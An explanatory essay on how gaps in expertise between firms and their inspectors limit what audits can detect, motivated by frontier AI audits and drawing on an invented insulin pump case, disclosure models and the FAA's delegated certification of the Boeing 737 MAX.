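# How the Expertise Gap Between AI Developers and Inspectors Limits What Audits Can Detect

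## What an inspector must know to audit a firm

After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, studied how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), states that the Boeing unit that made official safety findings for the FAA had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. Boeing's people had also designed the aircraft, while the FAA's engineers had to learn about it largely from what Boeing submitted.

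A similar difficulty arises wherever outsiders check a technology that its makers understand better. It now affects frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, because some developers let outside organisations assess their systems. What those organisations can find depends on what the developer shows them and how much of it they can understand. Debate has focused on access. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, a study of lawsuits over AI and other automated systems, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) write that people discuss expertise less often, though it matters a great deal to who can prove what.

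### What an audit does

In an audit, someone outside the firm makes a structured check of its claims or its compliance with a standard. An inspector, in the broad sense, is anyone who does this, such as a regulator, bank examiner, certifier or third-party auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as assurance, in which a qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims so that people who cannot look for themselves have grounds to rely on the result. Those grounds depend largely on whether the examiner is in fact qualified.

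An invented case shows where an audit can go wrong. A firm makes insulin pumps, which dose people with diabetes through the day. If the wearer resets the clock after a long flight, a software fault makes the pump lose its record of the last dose, and it may give another too soon. An inspector has to decide whether the pump can go on sale.

An inspector auditing an insulin pump with a faulty clock must first choose what to examine. If she spends the visit on the battery and the tubing, she will see no evidence of the fault. If she chooses the clock, she must then obtain evidence, and the firm may send a one-page summary of its tests instead of the logs. If she gets the logs, she must interpret them, and two doses eleven minutes apart could be the fault or could be a wearer correcting for a large meal. If she reads them correctly, somebody must still act on the finding by refusing approval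 or ordering a repair. The audit catches the fault only if all of these steps succeed, so it is no more likely to succeed than the weakest step.

An inspector needs expertise throughout the audit, most obviously when she interprets the logs. If she knows software, she will suspect the clock early, because clocks cause trouble in many programs, and she will know that logs ought to exist and ask for them by name. When the firm's engineers reply that the double dose is harmless, she must know enough to answer them, or she will drop the finding from her report. Cen and colleagues describe the same need in litigation, where expertise affects whether a party can request evidence precisely and rebut technical claims that a judge or jury would otherwise believe.

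### Expertise asymmetry and what it is not

Expertise asymmetry exists when the firm is better than the inspector at interpreting the same evidence and knowing what evidence to ask for. Several other conditions can lead an inspector to miss the same fault, and people often fail to distinguish between these causes. A useful test is to ask whether the inspector would find the fault if one thing about their situation changed.

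An inspector faces information asymmetry when the firm holds facts it has not shown her. Suppose a pump maker gives her every file it has. If she then finds the fault in the pump, she had lacked information. But if she cannot tell which of forty thousand files controls the pump's clock, she lacks expertise, and more disclosure may only slow her down.

Something close to this happened in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. As Cen and colleagues recount, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data for their articles. This left the newspapers with the labour and the risk of error, although OpenAI knew the data far better. The *Times* spent more than 150 hours on the work. After search results were deleted, for reasons the two sides dispute, it argued that OpenAI was better placed to do the searching. The newspapers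 were also working with tools and computers that OpenAI had set up, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, but it does show that a party can open its records and keep most of its advantage.

The two asymmetries also reinforce each other. An inspector cannot request a log that she does not know exists, and afterwards it may be hard to tell whether the firm withheld the log or she failed to ask for it.

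Independence, the inspector's freedom from pressure or reward by the firm, is distinct from competence. *Competence*, a chapter of the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) auditing standards, covers the knowledge, skills and abilities that auditors gain from education and experience, while GAO elsewhere defines independence of mind as a state free of influences that compromise professional judgement. If the pump inspector is a first-rate engineer who finds and reports the fault, but her manager overrules her to stay on good terms with the firm, more training for her won't solve the problem.

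*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that senior FAA managers sometimes acted against the safety recommendations of the agency's own technical experts to support Boeing's business interests. One dispute concerned a rudder cable on the 737 MAX. Such cases need careful interpretation, since a manager may overrule an expert simply because he thinks the expert is wrong. But a manager who cannot follow the technical argument may also find the firm's version easier to accept, in which case the shortage of expertise has only moved from the inspectors to their managers.

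Lack of staff time is a more mundane problem. An inspector with two weeks for a job that needs ten will miss things she is able to understand, and eight more weeks would fix that. The ratio of 1,500 to 45 is, on its face, evidence about staff time, and is little evidence of how much any of the 45 knew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review raised the office's capacity and its depth of experience as separate worries, and added that the engineers may have lacked technical insight because they had too little involvement in the work. In practice the two problems overlap, because an able inspector will learn the product if she has enough months, which an overstretched office seldom gives her.

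The remaining case is shared ignorance, where neither the firm nor the inspector knows of or understands the fault. The test is whether the firm's best engineer would also miss the fault if she were the inspector. If she would, no transfer of knowledge from the firm could have revealed it. Brundage and colleagues give reasons to expect this in frontier AI. Developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems, and the most capable systems tend to be the least understood because they are new.

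In a similar case from aviation, FAA guidance for test flights often assumed that a pilot would recognise a malfunction in one second and react within three more, and manufacturers seem to have designed aircraft around those times. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the assumption, but it did find FAA and NASA studies in which pilots took much longer, in some cases minutes. The regulator and manufacturers had kept relying on an assumption that existing research contradicted.

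An inspector who knows only what the firm knows is unlikely to find what it has overlooked, so she needs different knowledge. For example, a former diabetes nurse might realise that travellers reset their insulin pumps in a hurry and half asleep, which nobody on the firm's software team had considered. Brundage and colleagues expect outside auditors of AI to contribute in this way, by bringing in knowledge from other fields and noticing patterns across several companies. A firm usually knows more than its inspectors, but rarely about every subject that affects safety.

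### Field knowledge, system knowledge and know-how

Three kinds of expertise matter in an audit: general knowledge of the field, knowledge of the particular system under audit, and the unwritten know-how of the people who built it. An inspector can match the firm in field knowledge and still be far behind in the other two.

Field knowledge of insulin pumps includes how insulin acts in the body, how software keeps time and what the regulations require. Universities teach much of it, and a regulator can hire people who have it. The GAO standards require an audit team to collectively have the competence needed for its task. They let the team bring in specialists, whom auditors may judge by professional certificates, reputation and previous work. These criteria are sensible, but they mostly show field knowledge, and no certificate covers one firm's unreleased product.

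System knowledge is knowing, for example, which part of a particular pump's software handles the clock, what changed since the last version, and which other parts depend on it. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court treated field knowledge as a sufficient substitute. The case concerned TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. The defence asked for the source code, and the court refused, partly because the defence's supporting declaration showed a good understanding of the program's method, which patents and published articles also described.

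Cen and colleagues object that many different programs can implement the same method, and that the error may lie in the details of the program actually in use. Their best evidence is FST, another DNA program built on the same method. After a federal court ordered disclosure of FST's code, an audit found that the program left out certain weakly informative points in the DNA. This choice was not apparent from the method or the documentation, and later work showed that it overstated the likelihood of guilt. In 2021 a New Jersey court that had heard about FST granted a defendant access to TrueAllele's code, but courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings where the parties fought over it. Even an expert in the general method could not have deduced the FST flaw from it. Finding the flaw required someone to read FST's own code and have the skill to understand it.

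Governments have long acknowledged that manufacturers know their systems best. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains that aviation authorities around the world authorise manufacturers' own employees to judge compliance in order to use their knowledge of the product. The FAA has relied on this more heavily as aircraft have grown more complex. An outsider could in principle catch up by working on the product for a year or two, but most inspectors have several products to cover, and each new version makes part of what they learned obsolete. This happens fast with frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

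Know-how is harder to identify. One of the pump maker's engineers remembers that a contractor wrote the clock software and left before finishing it. She also knows that one test fails occasionally and that everyone just reruns it. She may not think of any of this as information, so she neither files it nor deliberately hides it. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit. Internal documents capture some of it, and Cen and colleagues note that such documents contain design decisions and organisational knowledge that outsiders can hardly infer, which is also why companies guard them. To learn what was never written down, an inspector has to talk to the builders or have been one herself.

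Investigators, like inspectors, work mainly from records, so it is hard for them to establish how often an audit fails because the inspector lacked know-how. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, for example, had an estimated 600,000 pages to draw on but only two dozen official interviews.

### Checking a claim and searching for a fault

How much of this expertise an inspector needs depends on the question she has to answer. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give the example of the amount of computing power used to train a model. The pump maker's equivalent might be a claim that the battery lasts 72 hours. The inspector knows from the claim what to measure, for how long, and what result would refute it. A careful technician with modest field knowledge could run this test.

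Searching for a fault that nobody has mentioned is a different task, because the inspector can't learn from a document that she should try resetting the pump's clock. If the pump has twenty on-off settings, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. Testing one a minute, day and night, would take her about two years, without covering the timing of doses or the habits of wearers. She has to guess where faults are likely, and good guesses depend on system knowledge and know-how, the kinds of expertise in which she is weakest.

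The two tasks also differ in how much a clean result shows. If the battery runs for 72 hours under fair conditions, that is good evidence for the claim, whatever the inspector's expertise. If she searches for faults and finds none, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely she was to find a fault if there was one. A report of "no faults found" is weak evidence of safety if the inspector did not know where to look, even though an expert's report would use the same words.

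Some audits fall between these extremes. An inspector who applies a detailed standard relies on the expertise of its writers, who have already worked out where familiar kinds of fault tend to occur. That helps less with a technology whose faults are unfamiliar. Nobody can verify a claim such as "this pump is acceptably safe" without searching for faults, even though the wording suggests otherwise. A firm that chooses the claims also chooses where the inspector looks. Every statement in the pump maker's file could be true while the clock goes unexamined. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of validating those the company has chosen.

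### Three older arrangements

Other industries have dealt for decades with firms that know more than their inspectors, and three of their arrangements differ in who supplies the expertise. The FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to make official findings on its behalf. Bank examiners are public officials who must themselves judge the mathematical models that banks use to estimate their own risks. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess certain products before sale. Member states designate these bodies, and the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the one that assesses its product.

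For audits of frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay these auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

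## How a gap in expertise leads to reliance on the firm's evidence

### A simple model of detection

The pump inspector's audit fails if she fails at any one step, and some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take a serious fault that really exists. Access is the probability that the inspector can obtain evidence of it. Coverage is the probability that, with access, she examines the part of the product where the fault shows. Recognition is the probability that she then understands what she is looking at, and action is the probability that her organisation reports a fault she has recognised. Then:

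detection rate = access × coverage × recognition × action

In a hypothetical audit, access is 0.8, coverage 0.5, recognition 0.2 and action 0.9. Multiplying these gives a detection rate of 7.2%. The audit misses about 93 of every 100 serious faults, even though the firm is fairly open and the inspector's managers nearly always back her.

If the firm opens all its records, access rises to 1 and the detection rate to 9%. If access stays at 0.8 but the inspector learns enough to raise recognition from 0.2 to 0.6, the detection rate reaches 21.6%. Added expertise raises the rate more here only because recognition started so low. More access would help more if the inspector were already an expert but the firm showed her almost nothing.

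### What a clean audit is worth

The detection rate also determines how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose that 10% of systems have a serious fault and that the inspector never reports a fault that isn't there. Out of 10,000 systems, 1,000 are faulty. An audit with a detection rate of 7.2% catches 72 of them and passes the other 928, along with all 9,000 sound systems. So 928 of the 9,928 systems that pass have a serious fault, which is 9.3%, compared with 10% before the audit.

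With a detection rate of 90%, the audit would pass only 100 faulty systems, and a clean result would lower the chance of a serious fault to 1.1%. The second figure comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. If p is the share of faulty systems and d is the detection rate, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Repeating a weak audit helps less than one might hope. Five clean audits, each with a detection rate of 7.2%, would lower the chance of a fault to 7.1% if their errors were independent. But inspectors with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

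The assumption of no false alarms overstates the reliability of an inspector who knows little. If she also reports a fault in 5% of sound systems, she raises 450 false alarms alongside the 72 real findings, and only about 14% of her reports are correct. The firm's engineers will usually be right when they say she has misread the logs. Her managers will learn to discount her reports and will be less likely to act when she is right.

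### Expertise affects several steps at once

The model's factors are not independent, because expertise also guides where an inspector looks and what she asks for. They can still be multiplied, since each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but changing one factor while holding the others fixed can be misleading.

Aviation offers some evidence that coverage and recognition move together. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a sociological study of how the FAA certifies aircraft, cites a 1989 internal FAA review that dealt with the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. The agency's staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or to verify that it met the rules. In the model's terms, the same lack of knowledge reduced both.

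If learning about the product raises access to 0.9, coverage to 0.8 and recognition to 0.6, the detection rate rises to 38.9%, much higher than raising recognition alone could achieve. The table compares the cases, again assuming that 10% of systems have a fault and that there are no false alarms.

| Change to the audit | Detection rate | Chance of a serious fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
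| None | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| Full access | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Recognition rises to 0.6 | 21.6% | 8.0% |
| Access rises to 0.9, coverage to 0.8 and recognition to 0.6 | 38.9% | 6.4% |
| All four factors rise to about 0.974 | 90% | 1.1% |

More access can also lower coverage. If the pump inspector receives every file and gets lost in them, so that coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the detection rate drops back to 7.2%. Wagner (2010) describes a related problem in US regulation, where Congress and the courts have not required anyone to filter the information sent to agencies, so the parties tend to send too much.

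The average also doesn't show which faults an inspector catches. Suppose half of all faults are familiar to her, with coverage of 0.9 and recognition of 0.4. The other half are unfamiliar, and she looks in the right place for them one time in ten and never recognises them. Average coverage and recognition are still 0.5 and 0.2, but the detection rate is now 13%, nearly twice the original figure. Someone who judged her by how many faults she reported would think better of her, even though she missed every unfamiliar one.

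### How reliance comes about

In practice, the firm produces most of the evidence and tends to submit what favours approval, although the model assumes the evidence already exists for the inspector to find. An inspector with little expertise cannot tell what the firm has left out or what the submitted evidence means, and she has nobody else to ask who knows the product as well as the firm does. She therefore bases her decision largely on the firm's account. This is the usual argument for why a gap in expertise leads to reliance, and people have disputed every step of it.

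An inspector who runs her own tests has more control over the results, but she may still need the firm's help to decide what to test. This isn't a problem when the question is definite, such as whether a battery lasts 72 hours. For less definite questions, somebody has to design the test, and Downer shows how much judgement this can take even when the test looks simple. To check that an engine can survive a collision with birds, engineers fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. Critics have argued for 250 knots, the highest speed at which aircraft may normally fly below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that the faster test would be easier on the engine, because at 200 knots a blade has to absorb the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted this. The answer depends on how the particular blades fracture, which the engine's maker understands much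 better than an inspector does.

Critics of the claim that firms submit favourable evidence point out that manufacturers do not want their products to kill people. This argument is quite strong in aviation. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s damaged the DC-10 airliner's reputation, airlines cancelled options to buy it, few bought its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Several US investigations of the FAA's use of manufacturers' employees largely dismissed worries about conflicts of interest on the grounds that the FAA and manufacturers both want safe aircraft.

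Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete. Manufacturers risk the whole company on a new design, so commercial pressure probably affects how much risk they will tolerate, and an engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. If the interests matched perfectly, the need for certification would be hard to explain. Selection can also happen in good faith. An engineer who summarises forty pages of pump logs will leave out whatever she regards as noise, which may include the double dose.

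A regulator that lacks expertise can hire specialists or consult outsiders. The FAA identified 23 technical fields in which it needed senior specialists of its own, but Downer reports that it authorised only 11 posts and filled 8. Other agencies have done better. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book on industry influence over regulators, cites several US public health agencies that built up their own scientific expertise. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter also point to US drug regulation as a complex field where regulation itself produces enough information to overcome the problem. How much a regulator relies on the firm therefore depends partly on budgets and institutions, and partly on how much of the relevant knowledge exists outside the firm.

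### Can a sceptical inspector force disclosure?

Economists have a well-known argument against the remaining claim, which is that an inspector who knows less than the firm cannot correct for its selection of evidence. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed "games of persuasion", in which a firm seeking a regulator's approval, or a salesman seeking a sale, chooses which data to show the decision-maker. Either may withhold data or describe them vaguely, but neither may lie. Sanford Grossman independently developed the same argument that year, as Hotz and Xiao recount.

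Suppose every pump maker has run a safety test scored from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (very safe), each score is equally likely, and the inspector knows the test took place. If all the firms kept quiet, she would assume the average score, 3. Firms with a 4 or a 5 would then prefer to show their results. Once they do, silence means a score of 1, 2 or 3, so she lowers her guess to 2, and firms with a 3 come forward. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, her guess falls to 1.5, and firms with a 2 disclose as well. Only firms with a 1 stay silent, so by assuming the worst about any missing result, the inspector learns every firm's score.

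Milgrom's result assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that the decision-maker can detect any withholding, and that she understands what she sees. An expertise gap undermines the last two assumptions.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a firm can hide bad evidence when the other side cannot tell whether it has any. Suppose that half of the pump makers never ran the test. Firms with a score of 3 or more still disclose, but firms with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and the inspector cannot distinguish them from firms that have no score. The inspector therefore mistakes a firm with the most dangerous pump for a mediocre one, because the best guess about any silent firm's score is now (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7, or about 2.6. Here 0.5 is the share of firms without a test and 0.2 is the share hiding a bad score.

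General knowledge of the field helps the inspector a good deal. If nine in ten makers run the test and she knows it, firms with a 2 disclose as well, and her guess about a silent firm drops to 1.7. It helps even more if she knows the test by name, because she can then demand it, and a firm can't excuse itself by saying it never ran the test. She can do this without knowing how the particular pump works. But she can't demand tests she has never heard of, and in a new technology those may be the ones that matter. Firms may also avoid running a test if they would have to reveal bad results, unless somebody requires the test.

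Firms with a lot of data can hide things more subtly. Gao (2024) models a sender who drops observations from a large dataset before submitting it. An inspector who receives ten thousand pump logs may struggle to notice that two hundred are missing, because the firm doesn't appear to be withholding anything.

Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, dropped the assumption that everyone understands what a seller discloses. They found that when too few customers can understand the information, sellers may not volunteer it. In the pump example, if the inspector cannot tell a good log from a bad one, the maker of a good pump gains nothing by sending her the log, so she can no longer treat a missing log as a bad sign.

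In their model, a law that forces disclosure helps customers who understand what is disclosed and makes no difference to those who do not. The model is about shoppers in a market, so it does not carry over exactly to inspectors, who can ask questions or bring in help. But it makes precise the point that access does little for someone who cannot interpret what she receives. All of these models also assume that the decision-maker can act on her suspicions. An inspector who cannot refuse approval over missing evidence gains little from scepticism, however expert she is.

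### McCarty's dependent regulator

In *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), the political scientist Nolan McCarty asks what happens to policy when regulators cannot develop their own expertise. He sets the question in the debate over financial reform after the crisis of 2007. Some people wanted to break up the large banks, and others opposed government intervention. The view that largely prevailed was to keep the industry's basic structure and give its regulators more capacity and power. That compromise depends on whether regulators can learn enough to use the power.

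McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) formally models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows much more about the effects of different policies, which the agency can learn about only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. McCarty's main result is that the more complex the subject, the more the outcome favours the firm. This does not require corruption. Moss and Carpenter explain that decisions in such a field can seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because the regulators need specialised information that only the industry has.

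A second result complicates the case for tougher regulators. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will take advantage of the work. For example, a pump maker may commission fewer studies of how travellers misuse the pump's clock, because the findings could give the regulator grounds for a costly new rule. The regulator then has less to learn from. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In Tai's model, an industry with some chance of influencing an official may produce more information in the hope of doing so, and that information improves policy.

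These results depend on the models' assumptions. The agency in McCarty's model has no outside source of knowledge, whereas real agencies usually have at least some. The models show that honest officials who reason well can end up favouring the firm simply because of how knowledge is distributed, but they do not measure how large this bias is in any real industry.

### Judging the people instead of the machine

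Downer, who published a later version of the study as *Trust and Technology* in 2010, goes further than McCarty. In Downer's view, the FAA could not fully assess an airliner even with unlimited money, because the rules constantly require interpretation, and interpreting them well takes tacit knowledge gained by working closely with the technology. The agency therefore relies on designees, employees of the manufacturer who work on the aircraft they assess and usually have 15 to 20 years of experience.

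On this account, the FAA's job is mainly to assess the people who build and test the aircraft, and it trusts their judgement of the aircraft itself. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. The agency chooses and trains the designees and checks their qualifications and experience. It also learns, from constant contact with engineers, which of them are careful and which have doubts about a design. Regulators in other industries do something similar. One at Britain's Ministry of Defence told an interviewer that a single organisation could contain some groups fit for safety-critical work and others that one wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine.

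To do this, an inspector still needs expertise, though of a different kind. Downer borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. Contributory expertise is what a person needs to take part in technical work, such as designing a wing. Interactional expertise is enough familiarity to talk with the people who do that work, follow their disagreements and judge whom to believe. Downer thinks the FAA has interactional expertise but lacks contributory expertise.

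The pattern of delegation supports this to some extent. In the 1989 review, the FAA branches responsible for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, while branches working on less novel subjects, such as aircraft structures, had delegated the least. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees per member of FAA certification staff rose from about 3 to 11, and to more than 30 in some of the most complex areas. A staff shortage could explain much of the overall growth, but it is less obvious why a shortage alone would make delegation heaviest in the newest technologies.

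Downer's view that the gap is inevitable is harder to accept. In 2004, GAO looked at the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken courses in management and human relations instead. Downer takes this as a sign that the agency's real work is to manage people. It might equally mean that the agency had let its engineers' knowledge decline, in which case part of the gap was avoidable.

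Another weakness of judging the people is that somebody has to decide whose opinion counts. Downer describes a long campaign for smoke hoods, backward-facing seats and other measures to help passengers survive a crash. Airlines resisted because of the cost and the effect on customers, and the FAA found it hard to argue back, since it had defined a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. A regulator who consults only the recognised experts in a field is likely to adopt their idea of what the problem is.

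### When reliance is reasonable

Relying on the firm's evidence can still make sense. Suppose the pump maker's engineer would recognise 80% of the faults in the logs and the inspector only 20%. If the engineer reports more than a quarter of the faults she recognises, the inspector will learn of more faults by asking her than by reading the logs. Because that threshold is low, a conscientious inspector can reasonably prefer the word of an engineer she does not entirely trust to her own reading. McCarty's argument for tolerating a biased regulator is similar. As Moss and Carpenter describe it, such a regulator may sometimes still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation at all.

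Aviation's accident record is at least consistent with this. GAO studied 163 major accidents that occurred between 1982 and 1991. Investigators had identified the causes of 120 of them, of which 12.5 per cent resulted from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7 per cent from human error. Manufacturers' employees did much of the FAA's certification work throughout those years. The figures don't separate the effect of certification from that of the manufacturers' own care.

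However, aviation may be a favourable case. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Downer quotes, observed that aviation profits depend on safety and that the victims of a crash are "neither hidden, random, nor delayed". The DC-10's maker lost customers because everyone could see the accidents and knew which aircraft was involved. A firm whose product does harm slowly, or to people who cannot trace the harm back to it, has much less reason to be candid with its inspector.

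A regulator can also learn whom to trust if similar products have been in service for years and someone has compared the designers' predictions with what happened. Downer later argued in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) that jetliners can be known in a way that nuclear reactors cannot, and elsewhere described restraint in innovation as commercial aviation's main safety strategy. When a technology changes quickly, the engineers' past successes are weaker evidence of their present judgement. In the worst case, neither the engineers nor the inspector who relies on them understands the new system.

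Candour also depends on the stakes. An engineer may readily report small faults that cost little to repair, yet face heavy pressure not to report one that would delay the whole product. An inspector who has come to trust her because she reported the small faults will expect too much candour about the serious ones. The 737 MAX went through delegated certification in an industry where crashes can ruin a manufacturer, so a strong shared interest in safety is evidently not enough by itself.

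Finally, relying on the firm can increase the need to rely on it, because inspectors who delegate the difficult work get less practice at it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also raised this danger. Inspectors may keep enough interactional expertise to judge the firm's engineers for some time, but probably not if they lose all contact with the technical work.

### Reliance and regulatory capture

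Critics often call a regulator who defers to industry "captured". The idea became prominent in the 1970s through University of Chicago economists such as George Stigler, who argued that industries come to control regulation and use it for their own benefit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use a narrower definition, under which benefit to the industry is not enough. To count as captured, regulation must repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

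The means they discuss include campaign contributions, threats of political or legal retaliation, and the "revolving door", through which officials leave for well-paid jobs in the firms they used to regulate. All of these give the official, or the politicians she answers to, a reason to favour the firm. An inspector who merely relies on the firm's evidence has no such reason, and would report a fault if she could see it. Knowing what the firm's engineers know would change her decision, whereas an official hoping for a job at the firm would decide differently if that hope were gone.

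A captured regulator and an honest one that relies on the firm's expertise can look the same from outside, since the decisions of both tend to follow the firm's wishes. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, proposes presuming capture when an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated firms propose. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the industry set out to change the policy and succeeded. McCarty's model counts against Shapiro's presumption, because an honest agency in a complex field would produce the same pattern. But intent is hard to prove, and a firm that benefits from its regulator's ignorance may never need to do anything improper. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture.

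In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, regulators adopt the industry's view so thoroughly that they sincerely believe they serve the public by advancing the industry's aims. A gap in expertise makes this easier. An inspector who has learned everything she knows about insulin pumps from the people who make them will tend to share their sense of which faults are serious. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the firms had deliberately worked to bring it about and it had harmed the public.

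Distinguishing corruption from a lack of expertise matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Some economists have proposed dividing the oversight of an industry among several agencies to make it harder and more expensive for a firm to corrupt them all. Moss and Carpenter warn that if the regulators' real problem is a lack of expertise, this division could reduce each agency's capacity and make it more dependent on the industry.

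## Delegated certification: what the FAA saw of the Boeing 737 MAX

### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the FAA has approved its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), lets the FAA delegate its part of this work to a qualified private person or organisation, including examining, testing and inspecting, and even issuing the certificate.

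Delegation is older than the FAA. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by five experts whom the Transportation Secretary appointed after the 737 MAX crashes to review the FAA's aircraft certification process, traces it to 1927, when the government appointed the first aviation medical examiners. The government began appointing engineers after a 1938 law, and in 1956 it first delegated authority to a whole manufacturer. Congress reviewed the system in 1973, when Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The head of the FAA replied that the agency had a practical need for private expertise, and the system stayed the same.

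The present form, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from a 2005 FAA rule, and Boeing moved to it in 2009. The FAA authorises a unit inside the company, whose members make official findings while on the company's payroll. An engineer serving as an individual designee has an FAA adviser who observes and rates her work. Under ODA, the company selects the members according to FAA guidelines, and an FAA team audits the unit as a whole. If Downer is right that the FAA works mainly by judging people, ODA took away some of its means of judging them.

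Staff numbers explain much of the system's appeal. The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 employees in 2020 and drew on about 7,500 designees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites FAA data showing that four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

The FAA's policy is to delegate routine work and keep whatever is new or critical to safety. Designees may not approve unproven technology. Applying this policy requires recognising what is new, but the FAA learns about a design largely from the manufacturer.

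### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that dates from 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous generation's, so Boeing had to position them differently. This changed how the aircraft handled, and without software to compensate, the aircraft might not have met an FAA rule on handling in tight, high-speed turns.

Boeing's solution was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift, or stalls. When a sensor showed a high angle while a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a small movable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder on the control column, which gave the controls the feel the rules required.

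The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. It could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, when MCAS activated more than 20 times, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. The day before the first crash, the same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Pilots could therefore recover from the fault if they recognised it in time, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

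### What Boeing told the FAA, and when

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to their minutes, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had, and a Boeing designee agreed. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines obliged it to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots of the previous model. By early 2017, Southwest had firm orders for 200 of the aircraft.

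The Joint Authorities Technical Review also recorded a more innocent reason. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. The panel thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have told the FAA MCAS was new. On the MAX, the software moved the stabiliser to change how the controls felt, a use the regulations had never accounted for.

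The form of the application made MCAS harder to notice. Boeing applied to amend the existing 737 certificate, so the FAA reviewed only the changes and whatever they affected. Many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of those for the previous model, and the description of MCAS was split across several of them. Some FAA staff may have heard briefings on it, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's engineers would not have learned from the submitted documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

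The FAA was most likely to learn of the danger from the safety analyses. A functional hazard assessment lists the ways a function can go wrong and rates how severe each would be, so that engineers can decide how much protection the design needs. The FAA received this information for MCAS only when the agency was ready to authorise its official test flights, much too late to influence the design. It also received only a summary, while the detailed analysis, including important assumptions, stayed in internal Boeing papers called coordination sheets.

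Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move it about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found this test result recorded in at least six coordination sheets from 2015 to 2018. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing the sheets with the FAA, and that the rules did not require it to.

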